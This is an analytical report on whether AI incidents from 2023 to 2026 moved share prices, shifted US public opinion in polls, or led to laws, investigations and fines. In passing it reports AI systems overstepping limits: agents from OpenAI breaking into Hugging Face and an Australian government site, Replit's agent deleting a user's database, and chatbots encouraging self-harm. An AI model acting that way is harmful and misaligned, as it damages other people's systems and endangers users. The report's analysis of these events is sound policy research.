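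Companies rarely told investors about specific incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and that only 1% led to a change in filings that referred to the specific incident. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) followed 307 incidents at 21 listed companies through the next 12 months of filings and also found that companies seldom mentioned specific incidents.

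One explanation is that most incidents cost companies too little to matter to investors. But Allmendinger and colleagues had no data on costs, so they could not distinguish incidents that cost a company nothing from those whose costs it did not disclose.

### Companies without a share price

Event studies miss much of the recent history of AI misbehavior. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the US securities regulator. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

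A private company has no public share price, so the substitutes are its funding, revenue and customers, all of which are poor measures of a single episode's effect. A funding round may come months after a scandal, and its investors will also have considered the company's latest model and growth. Revenue figures are often unaudited annualized rates, which multiply a recent month's sales by 12, and some reach the press through unnamed sources.

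Growth can also hide lost sales. If a company's revenue would have risen from $100 million to $400 million in a year but a scandal held it to $300 million, the scandal cost the company $100 million in sales. The published figures would show only that revenue had tripled. Rapid growth after a scandal therefore doesn't show that the company lost no sales.

The known effects on individual companies vary widely. Replit offered Jason Lemkin a refund for the deleted database, and he went on using the product. xAI announced its Pentagon contract six days after Grok praised Hitler, though the Pentagon had presumably begun choosing its contractors before then.

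Character.AI gave up more when it stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18, which cut off part of its audience from its main product, and agreed to settle five lawsuits. The total cost can't be calculated without the settlement terms and the revenue from those users. But these changes followed lawsuits over deaths, and nothing comparable had happened after chatbots made strange or hateful remarks.

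The break-ins of 2026 also led OpenAI to shelve a model release over safety concerns. Such a delay could cost far more than a refund, but some of that cost would have come from the company's own caution, so it wouldn't directly measure how customers felt about the break-ins.

### Did investors learn to ignore misbehavior?

If investors had learned to ignore AI misbehavior, later failures should have caused smaller losses than earlier ones of similar severity. Alphabet's shares did fall less the second time than the first, but those are only two cases, and Song and colleagues found the opposite trend across 120.

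Investors may instead have reacted to misbehavior only when it changed a company's competitive position. One way to test this is to look at rivals' shares, which should rise if a failure mainly sends customers elsewhere and fall if it threatens the whole industry, for instance by making strict regulation more likely. Microsoft's shares rose on the day Alphabet's fell over Bard, which fits a shift of customers, although Microsoft's launch of its own chatbot a day earlier could also explain the rise. In the study of five financial companies, the wider industry lost 0.13% over three days, which fits an industry-wide threat but is a very small effect.

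*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measured how strongly share prices respond to competition in AI, using major model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over five days around these releases, companies whose shares tend to rise with AI progress outperformed those whose shares do not by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjustment for other common influences on returns. The adjusted figure is only weakly significant.

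*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reports an exploratory study of 31 companies around a February 2026 event that suggested AI agents could speed up the replacement of old computer systems. Share prices fell most at the companies whose revenue this threatened most. Investors were reacting to how well the agents might work, not to any failure.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tested whether share prices reflect a more general fear of AI's risks. Shen used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to build daily measures of news about different kinds of AI risk, then estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in those measures. If investors think they can't avoid such a risk by spreading their money across many companies, they should demand higher returns on the shares most exposed to it.

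Only news about misinformation showed this pattern reliably. Shares that responded most to it earned about 0.5% a month more than those that responded least, after adjustment for standard risk factors. Peaks in the misinformation measure came mostly from policy news, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, so investors may have been more concerned about regulation than about false information. News about AI safety and system failures did not form a distinct enough theme to test. Shen had expected such failures to affect mainly the company responsible, so the study provides little evidence of how much a company might lose when its own product misbehaves.

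The cases favor the competitive explanation for large technology companies, but the claim that investors never price in the harm itself is too strong. Song and colleagues included safety and privacy failures in their ranking, and research on corporate misconduct found larger losses for more severe events. Investors probably do count the harm when they expect it to lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. A cleaner test would need a grave failure at a listed company whose competitive position was not in doubt. The Alphabet cases don't meet that condition, because investors were already worried about the future of search on both days.

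## Did any single episode change public opinion about AI?

There is no good evidence that any single episode changed what Americans think of AI, although Sydney or the break-ins of 2026 could have had an effect. Worry about AI rose sharply in 2023 and, by some measures, again between 2025 and early 2026. Both rises happened over many months, during which there was plenty of other AI news, especially about ChatGPT and jobs. The best comparison of opinion before and after the break-ins shows almost no change.

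### A test for crediting an episode

Crediting an episode with a shift in opinion requires a pollster to have asked the same question in the same way before and after it. The change must also be larger than sampling error, the difference that chance alone produces between two samples of the same population. And no other event between the two polls should be able to explain the change.

Comparing polls that asked different questions can suggest a change in opinion that never happened. In an Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll in late September, after the break-ins, 64% said it was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The gap is more likely to come from two pollsters asking different samples in different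 ways than from the break-ins calming people down.

The hardest problem is separating one episode's effect from that of other events, because AI news rarely stops. Researchers can partly address this by interviewing the same people twice and checking whether those who followed the news changed their minds more than the rest. They can also ask a randomly chosen group to read about an incident and compare its answers with those of a group that didn't. Because the groups are random, other news can't explain a difference between them. But answers given a few minutes after reading an article don't show whether the effect would last until the next week.

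### Three points in September

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 2026, 39% of respondents said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The increase seemed to reflect that autumn's news. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and the August figure presumably comes from a political survey of 1,215 adults that Ipsos (2026) conducted for Reuters.

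The margin of error on a change between two polls is roughly:

M = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents, and 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence level. With these figures:

M = 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64/1,215 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277) = 0.038

The margin of error on the change between the two polls is 3.8 percentage points, larger than the 3-point rise. The pollsters' own margins, 2.9 points in August and 3 in September, are slightly wider than this formula assumes and would bring the figure to about 4. The actual change in negative views could therefore be anywhere from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Reuters/Ipsos would have needed about 2,000 respondents in each month for a 3-point rise to exceed the margin.

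The 39% was also the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, but this is weak evidence that opinion changed. If the pollsters asked every month, September was the seventh time, and the latest of seven results would be the highest about one time in seven by chance alone.

Even a significant rise would have been hard to attribute to any one event. The August interviews took place from August 21 to 24, a month after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the 36% already included any immediate effect of that news. METR's report on the attack, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Anthropic's fourth break-in all came between the two polls.

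### The jump of 2023

The Pew Research Center runs the longest regular series of surveys. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) lists the exact dates of each survey, so readers can compare the results with the timing of the main episodes.

| Episode | More concerned, survey before | More concerned, survey after | Change in points |
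|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, February 2023 | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (July 31 to August 6, 2023) | +14 |
| Gemini's images, February 2024 | 52% (July 31 to August 6, 2023) | 51% (August 2024) | −1 |
| Grok's Hitler posts and Replit, July 2025 | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | +2 |

Only the first change is large. Concern had apparently been steady before that jump, because the 2022 figure was almost the same as the 37% Pew found in November 2021, when it described AI in slightly different words.

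The Sydney episode happened during the period when concern jumped, but so did ChatGPT's first months of mass use and the rest of that spring's AI news. Pew did not survey between December and the end of July, so its data can't show whether concern rose in February or in May.

Concern rose by between 13 and 16 points in every age group, according to figures in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), and then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years. A lasting rise across all ages fits people starting to hear about AI better than it fits ten days of odd transcripts from Sydney, which had a waiting list. Sydney may still have contributed by giving people an early and memorable reason to distrust chatbots.

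By mid-May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults had found that 61% thought AI could threaten humanity's future and 22% disagreed, according to i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk*. That figure can't be attributed to the episode with Bing's Sydney chatbot without results for the same question from January, before the episode.

### Gemini, Grok and Replit

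Pew's series shows no visible effect from Gemini's images. In separate surveys for Bentley University, the share of Americans who believed AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The Gemini controversy and the glue-on-pizza advice both came between those two surveys and may have slowed the decline, but they did not prevent it.

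That decline is the best polling evidence that people were getting used to AI, though not necessarily to its failures. But in 2026 Gallup's figure was back at 39%, almost exactly where it had started.

Quinnipiac University's poll shows a larger rise. The share of respondents who said AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Newsmax reported that the March survey had 1,397 respondents and a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the 2025 survey was of similar size, the margin of error on the change is under 5 points, so the 11-point rise is larger than sampling error would explain.

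Grok's remarks about "white genocide," its Hitler posts, Replit's deletion of a database, the Raine family's lawsuit and the scandal over sexualized images all fell in those 11 months, as did much news about layoffs. The rise can't be attributed to any one episode because so many happened in the same period.

Pew's results make a strong effect from Grok or Replit less likely. Concern rose by only 2 points between its June 2025 survey, before both episodes, and its June 2026 survey, after them. The two pollsters may have differed because Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited, while Quinnipiac's respondents have to choose a side or give no opinion. Quinnipiac's share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while its share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. Much of the rise in the share expecting more harm may therefore have come from people who had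 been undecided, although separate samples can't show how individuals moved.

A month after the events of July 2025, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults found that 77% worried AI could stir up political chaos, 71% worried it would put too many people out of work permanently, and two-thirds worried people would give up human relationships for AI companions (Newsmax, *Reuters/Ipsos Poll*, 2025). These worries had little to do with chatbots that praise Hitler or agents that delete databases.

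### The polls of autumn 2026

Pew's latest survey ended on June 28, 2026, less than three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so it can serve only as a baseline. Quinnipiac comes closest to a proper test, because it asked its question about harm in March and again in September, after the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and weeks of national coverage. In September, 53% expected more harm than good, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described as "little changed" from 55% in March.

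This is good evidence that the autumn's news did not greatly change Americans' overall judgment of AI, but weaker evidence that they ignored the break-ins. The question was about people's own daily lives, and someone might find the attack alarming without expecting an agent to disrupt theirs. Other news between March and September could also have improved people's view of AI and hidden any effect of the break-ins.

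In an October poll, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked more directly about risks. The Pulse of NH reported the results in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The table shows the poll's main question beside those of the other autumn polls.

| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 1,277 adults, four days to September 20 | Is AI's impact on society positive or negative? | 39% negative, 11% positive |
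| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published September 30 | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 53% more harm, 34% more good |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 adults, September 24 to 28 | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 2,545 adults, October 9 to 13 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% of respondents had a negative view of AI's effect on society, compared with 57% in an October poll three weeks later. The main difference between the polls was probably the answers people could give. Half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or did not answer, whereas nearly everyone in the October poll chose a side.

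In the October poll, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for many jobs disappearing and 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI. The break-ins may explain why hacking ranked highest, but the poll has no earlier figure for hacking, and some respondents may have been thinking of criminals who use AI rather than agents acting by themselves.

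Quinnipiac also asked respondents which worried them more, and 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said autonomous agents doing so. In mid-September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The two findings are compatible, since a person may fear agents and still fear other people more.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from September 18 to 21, has a more alarming headline than Quinnipiac's poll. It found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. Opinions about risk may have changed while opinions about daily life did not. The party gap suggests that politics affected how people reacted to the news.

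Poll results on fear of extinction depend heavily on the wording of the question. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. In October, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The September figure includes people who were only somewhat concerned about a possibility, while the October figure counts only those who thought the risk was high. Neither figure can be compared with the 61% from May 2023 to show that fear has grown or faded.

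### Awareness, worry and support for rules

The public had apparently not lost interest. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, and the question was about the companies' appeals, not the break-ins. Still, the figure suggests the story reached well beyond people who work with AI.

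People who followed the story drew different conclusions from it. In the same poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm and 55% thought a slowdown would be good, but only 39% called AI's present impact negative. Many people apparently worry more about the harm AI could do in the future than about its effects so far.

Support for caution was high long before the break-ins. In 2025, 77% of respondents to the Axios Harris poll said businesses should get AI right even if that delayed progress (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 2025). That December, 8 in 10 registered voters favored careful development over rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). In September 2026, 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said safe and responsible development mattered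 more than staying ahead of the rest of the world.

Since the questions differ, the lower figure in 2026 doesn't mean that support had fallen. With support already near 80%, even a frightening episode might hardly move it. To detect a change, a poll would have to measure how strongly people hold the view, or what they would give up for it. Quinnipiac came closer when it asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development." Support was 86%, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Without an earlier survey with the same choices, these figures can't be attributed to the break-ins.

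### Jobs as a rival explanation

Fear of job losses is a better explanation than any single episode for why attitudes soured after 2025. It rose in every long-running survey series before the break-ins. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share of people expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% between April 2025 and March 2026, a larger increase than in the share answering "more harm." The share of employed people at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. In Gallup's surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 73% to 79% in a year.

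By June 2026, several large companies had given people reason to worry by announcing job cuts connected with AI. One of them, the software firm Intuit, was laying off 17% of its workforce. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people that month, 53% feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and 73% were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in 2023 (CNA, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*). Most of the worry of autumn 2026 therefore existed before the public had heard of the Hugging Face attack.

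Pew's figures by age allow a rough check of whether fear for jobs drives concern about AI. If it does, concern should have risen most in the age groups whose expectations about jobs worsened most. The table shows the changes from 2024 to 2026, in percentage points.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65 and over | +5 | 0 |
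| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The groups fall in the same order in both columns, but this is only suggestive because there are just four groups, each with a larger margin of error than the whole sample. Young adults also have worries besides jobs. Pew's earlier research found that they largely expect AI to make human connection and creativity harder to come by. And people who turn against AI for any reason may answer every question about it more negatively, including the one on jobs.

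The share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. A scandal that changed their minds should have produced one large increase, but concern rose by 8 points in each year, and only the second year included Grok's Hitler posts and Replit's database deletion.

By autumn 2026, people seem to have worried about losing control of AI about as much as they worried about losing work to it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The break-ins may have helped raise concern about control to that level, but nobody can tell without an earlier survey to compare with.

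### Worried, but about other things first

AI hardly appears in the answers when pollsters ask an open or general question about the country's problems. In the August 2026 Ipsos survey, taken a month after OpenAI's admission, 22% chose the economy, unemployment and jobs as the most important problem facing the United States, 13% chose threats to democracy and 11% chose corruption. AI was not a listed category. Respondents who thought of it may have chosen "other," which drew just 7% in total.

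Political scientists call an issue salient when it is at the front of people's minds. Low salience could mean indifference, but the question allowed only one answer, so someone seriously worried about AI but more worried about the rent would not have chosen AI. People who fear losing their jobs to AI could also have chosen the economy, so the categories probably miss some concern about AI.

Indifferent people would probably have no opinion about AI, but the share who gave Quinnipiac no view on whether it would do more good or harm fell from 18% in April 2025 to 13% in September 2026. Two-thirds of the October respondents opposed building new data centers, which had become an issue in the midterm elections. That is a sign of engagement, although complaints about data centers' noise and power demands are different from complaints about AI misbehavior.

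Voters may give AI low priority partly because they feel nothing can be done about it. In the October poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI, so worried voters had no obvious way to vote on the issue. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main fear about AI was job losses, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

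## Which episodes led to laws, investigations or fines?

By late November 2026, the deaths of chatbot users were the only episodes closely tied to new laws, which California and New York had passed. The agent break-ins had led to more activity in Washington than any earlier episode, but Congress had not passed a law in response. No authority is known to have fined a company over any of the main episodes.

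A letter or hearing shows that officials are paying attention, while a statute or fine changes what a company must do or pay. A subpoena falls in between, because the company must answer it but doesn't have to change how it operates.

### Why some events change policy

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that puts a problem on the policy agenda. Birkland's *After Disaster* examines the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a specific community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. It is only "potential" because nobody can tell how much it will matter until its effects appear. Birkland looks for those effects over the following two years.

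The political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking in Congress as three separate streams: problems, proposals already worked out, and politics, including whether the people in power are willing to act. In his account, a "window" for new policy opens when an advocate can join all three. An event supplies only the problem. Birkland concludes that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but do not create policies by themselves.

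Kingdon also described a slower route, in which officials conclude that they have a problem because an indicator, such as the crime rate, is getting worse. Repeated episodes could therefore make the press less interested and the government more likely to act. An editor is less surprised by the tenth death after conversations with a chatbot than by the first, but a legislator has better evidence of a problem after ten.

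### The official record

Each delay below starts on the day the episode became widely known. The long delays for Sydney and Gemini are upper limits, because individual legislators may have sent earlier letters that attracted little notice.

| Episode | First known official act | Days until it | Strongest act by late November 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, February 2023 | Question at a Senate hearing, September 12, 2023 | 208 | The same question | No |
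| Gemini's images, February 2024 | Order on "woke AI," July 23, 2025 | 517 | The same order | On federal agencies, not on Google |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Poland's letter to the European Commission, July 9, 2025 | 1 | Turkish court's block on some content | Yes, in Turkey |
| Replit, July 2025 | None known | – | None known | – |
| Users' deaths, from March 2023 | Belgian state secretary's meeting with the family | A few | State laws on companion chatbots | Yes |
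| Grok's images, from December 2025 | UK and EU demands to X, January 5, 2026 | About 7 | California's order to stop, and temporary bans in Malaysia and Indonesia | Yes |
| Agent break-ins, disclosed from July 2026 | Bill in the US House, July 23, 2026 | 2 | Federal subpoenas and California's lawsuit | Companies must answer, but no court has ruled |

Replit's deletion barely meets Birkland's definition, because it did little lasting harm and left little for a regulator to do.

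The table leaves out the EU's AI Act, the best-known AI law of the period, because none of these episodes caused it. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nearly two years before the Sydney episode, though legislators could still change the text after ChatGPT appeared.

### After the deaths

On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The orders came about two weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. They went to Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the parent company of Character.AI (FTC, 2025). The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, approve characters, test for harm before and after release, and enforce age limits.

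The three commissioners approved the orders unanimously, under a power to conduct studies that "do not have a specific law enforcement purpose." The companies had to answer, but the FTC was not accusing them of breaking the law. The announcement mentions no death, and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of companion chatbots, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). The Raines' lawsuit may have sped up a study that officials already wanted. The FTC does not appear to have published its findings.

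California's Senate Bill 243 was proposed on January 30, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. That was about three months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death and seven months before the Raines' suit, so the Raine case can't have prompted the bill. It may have helped the bill become law, since the governor approved it on October 13, after the Raines sued, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). One analysis for the California Legislature justified the bill by citing users who had become intensely dependent on chatbots and others who had been encouraged to harm themselves.

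The law gives operators of companion chatbots four main duties:

- They must tell users clearly that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human.
- They must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services, and publish the details. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) reproduces the wording.
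- They must warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for minors.
- From July 1, 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 plus lawyers' fees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. That is a small sum for a large company, but it means enforcement doesn't depend on a regulator choosing to act.

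Legislators weakened the bill by replacing independent audits with self-reporting and exempting smart speakers and video games, and they lost some supporters as a result, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. A year later, in September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

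New York also passed a second, much broader law on AI companions. The first, in force since November 2025, requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect in January. It bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" features for users under 18, including claims to have emotions, flattery and encouragement to keep conversations secret. Tech:NYC, an industry group, complained of the law's "vague language", according to The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children’s use of AI chatbots*. Hochul was running for reelection amid warnings about much larger dangers from AI, so the autumn's alarm about agents may have made a law about children easier to pass.

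Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 in response to cases of chatbots grooming children and driving them to suicide, Medill (2026) reported. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, in front of parents whose children had died or harmed themselves, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

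The House passed a different bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117 on June 29. It would require parental controls for chatbots, but it combined 12 earlier bills and is mostly about other online platforms, so the chatbot deaths were at most one reason for it. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that senators from both parties opposed it because it lacked a "duty of care," a stricter obligation to prevent harm. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff had proposed another bill on children and chatbots six days before the House vote, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Almost nobody in Congress disputed the problem, but members could not agree on one remedy, and none of the three bills is known to have become law by late November.

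### After the break-ins

Birkland argues that a large event eventually becomes a symbol, and each group can give it the meaning that best serves its goals. Members of Congress did this with the Hugging Face attack within weeks.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill may not cover the attack that its sponsors were responding to. It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system offered to third parties, whereas the July attack began inside a test and used an unreleased model (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill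 Switch Bill*, 2026). That mismatch, and the two days between OpenAI's admission and the bill, suggest that much of the proposal was ready beforehand. The bill was still in committee on November 26.

The FRONTIER Act was under way before the attack became public, because it grew out of a June draft. It covers transparency, audits and incident reports at companies that develop the most advanced models. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). This is what Birkland means by an event speeding up an existing trend. By November, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill to require more incident reporting and to let states keep stricter laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

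Two other proposals responded more directly to the attack. On September 3, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, who had helped lead the House letter about Grok's posts, and Mike Lawler announced a bill on security standards for agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). By October 1, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). "These AI agents are committing cyberattacks," Hawley said (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). The bill would extend the main US anti-hacking law to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions.

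In another set of negotiations, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a safety bill largely because of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, according to unnamed sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The resignation is closer to what Kingdon called a symbol, which catches on because it expresses something people already vaguely sense. It isn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because a resignation harms nobody.

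The FTC's investigation went further than its 2025 study because it concerned possible violations of the law. On September 30, the agency confirmed that it was examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies for unfair or deceptive practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). On October 15, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) revealed that the agency had sent subpoenas. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that they covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and that the FTC also planned to question top executives. Axios had reported in September that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, the attack can't have prompted the investigation. The FTC is not known to have announced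 any result by late November.

Hawley opened his own inquiry into OpenAI in early September, and on September 30 he chaired a hearing titled "Rogue AI." Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify. Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and safeguards. The hearing ended without the senators agreeing on what to do next, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

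The day before, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding," but the newsletter AI Central noted that it has no enforcement mechanism. At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that companies could simply stop being morally bound. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that after a focusing event, some groups try to expand the issue and others try to contain it. The accord could help contain the issue by giving reluctant members of Congress a reason to wait, though there is no direct evidence that its authors intended this.

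When a government outside the United States appears slow to react, the reason may be that it was notified late. According to AI Central, OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had reached non-public files on an Australian site for Medicare statistics.

California and New York legislators passed safety laws for developers of advanced AI in 2025, before the break-ins. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that on September 4 the legislators who wrote those laws and a later one in Illinois called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". They asked the companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development because they expected the technology to move faster than government.

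Others also acted under existing law without waiting for Congress. On September 29 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It is asking the court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit." California filed its own suit in November.

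### Repetition, victims and power

Official attention did not fall as episodes accumulated. The first known official response came months after the Sydney episode, but one day after Grok's antisemitic posts, and officials took stronger measures over Grok's images than over its posts. The response to the deaths grew from a Belgian official's remarks in 2023 to one California statute in 2025 and stricter laws in two states in 2026. Eight states also sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. In Kingdon's terms, the deaths resemble a worsening indicator more than a single focusing event, because families disclosed them one at a time, often months later.

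Counting official acts per episode can understate the government response to repeated incidents. The FTC covered many incidents with one investigation, so the count per episode would fall even if officials were paying more attention. It is also unclear whether repetition by itself strengthened the response, because the victims, the available laws and the political setting changed too.

Harm to children helped produce a unanimous committee vote, and legislators had simple remedies available, such as reminders and referrals to crisis lines. Agents that break into computers have fewer obvious victims, and there is no agreed way to contain them. But sympathetic victims did not guarantee legislation, since the federal bills on children also stalled.

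How quickly governments acted depended partly on jurisdiction, since British and European regulators could apply their existing platform laws to Grok's images. After Grok's antisemitic posts, Beacken and Becker complained in *Chatbot Grok Doesn’t Glitch—It Reflects X* (2025) that the United States had no coherent national policy on such risks. State attorneys general later partly filled the gap with consumer protection law.

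The Democrats who wrote to xAI in 2025 could not compel it to answer because their party did not control Congress. They won both chambers in November 2026, and their oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A new bipartisan House caucus also intends to act as a rapid-response group when AI systems malfunction.

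New laws are less certain. Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation of AI, and the Democrats' 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster and the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) therefore predicts friction and investigations more than major legislation. AI failures would then bring more attention than consequences in 2027, whether or not officials had grown used to them. It is too early to say that the break-ins failed to change the law, because the two-year period Birkland uses runs until July 2028.
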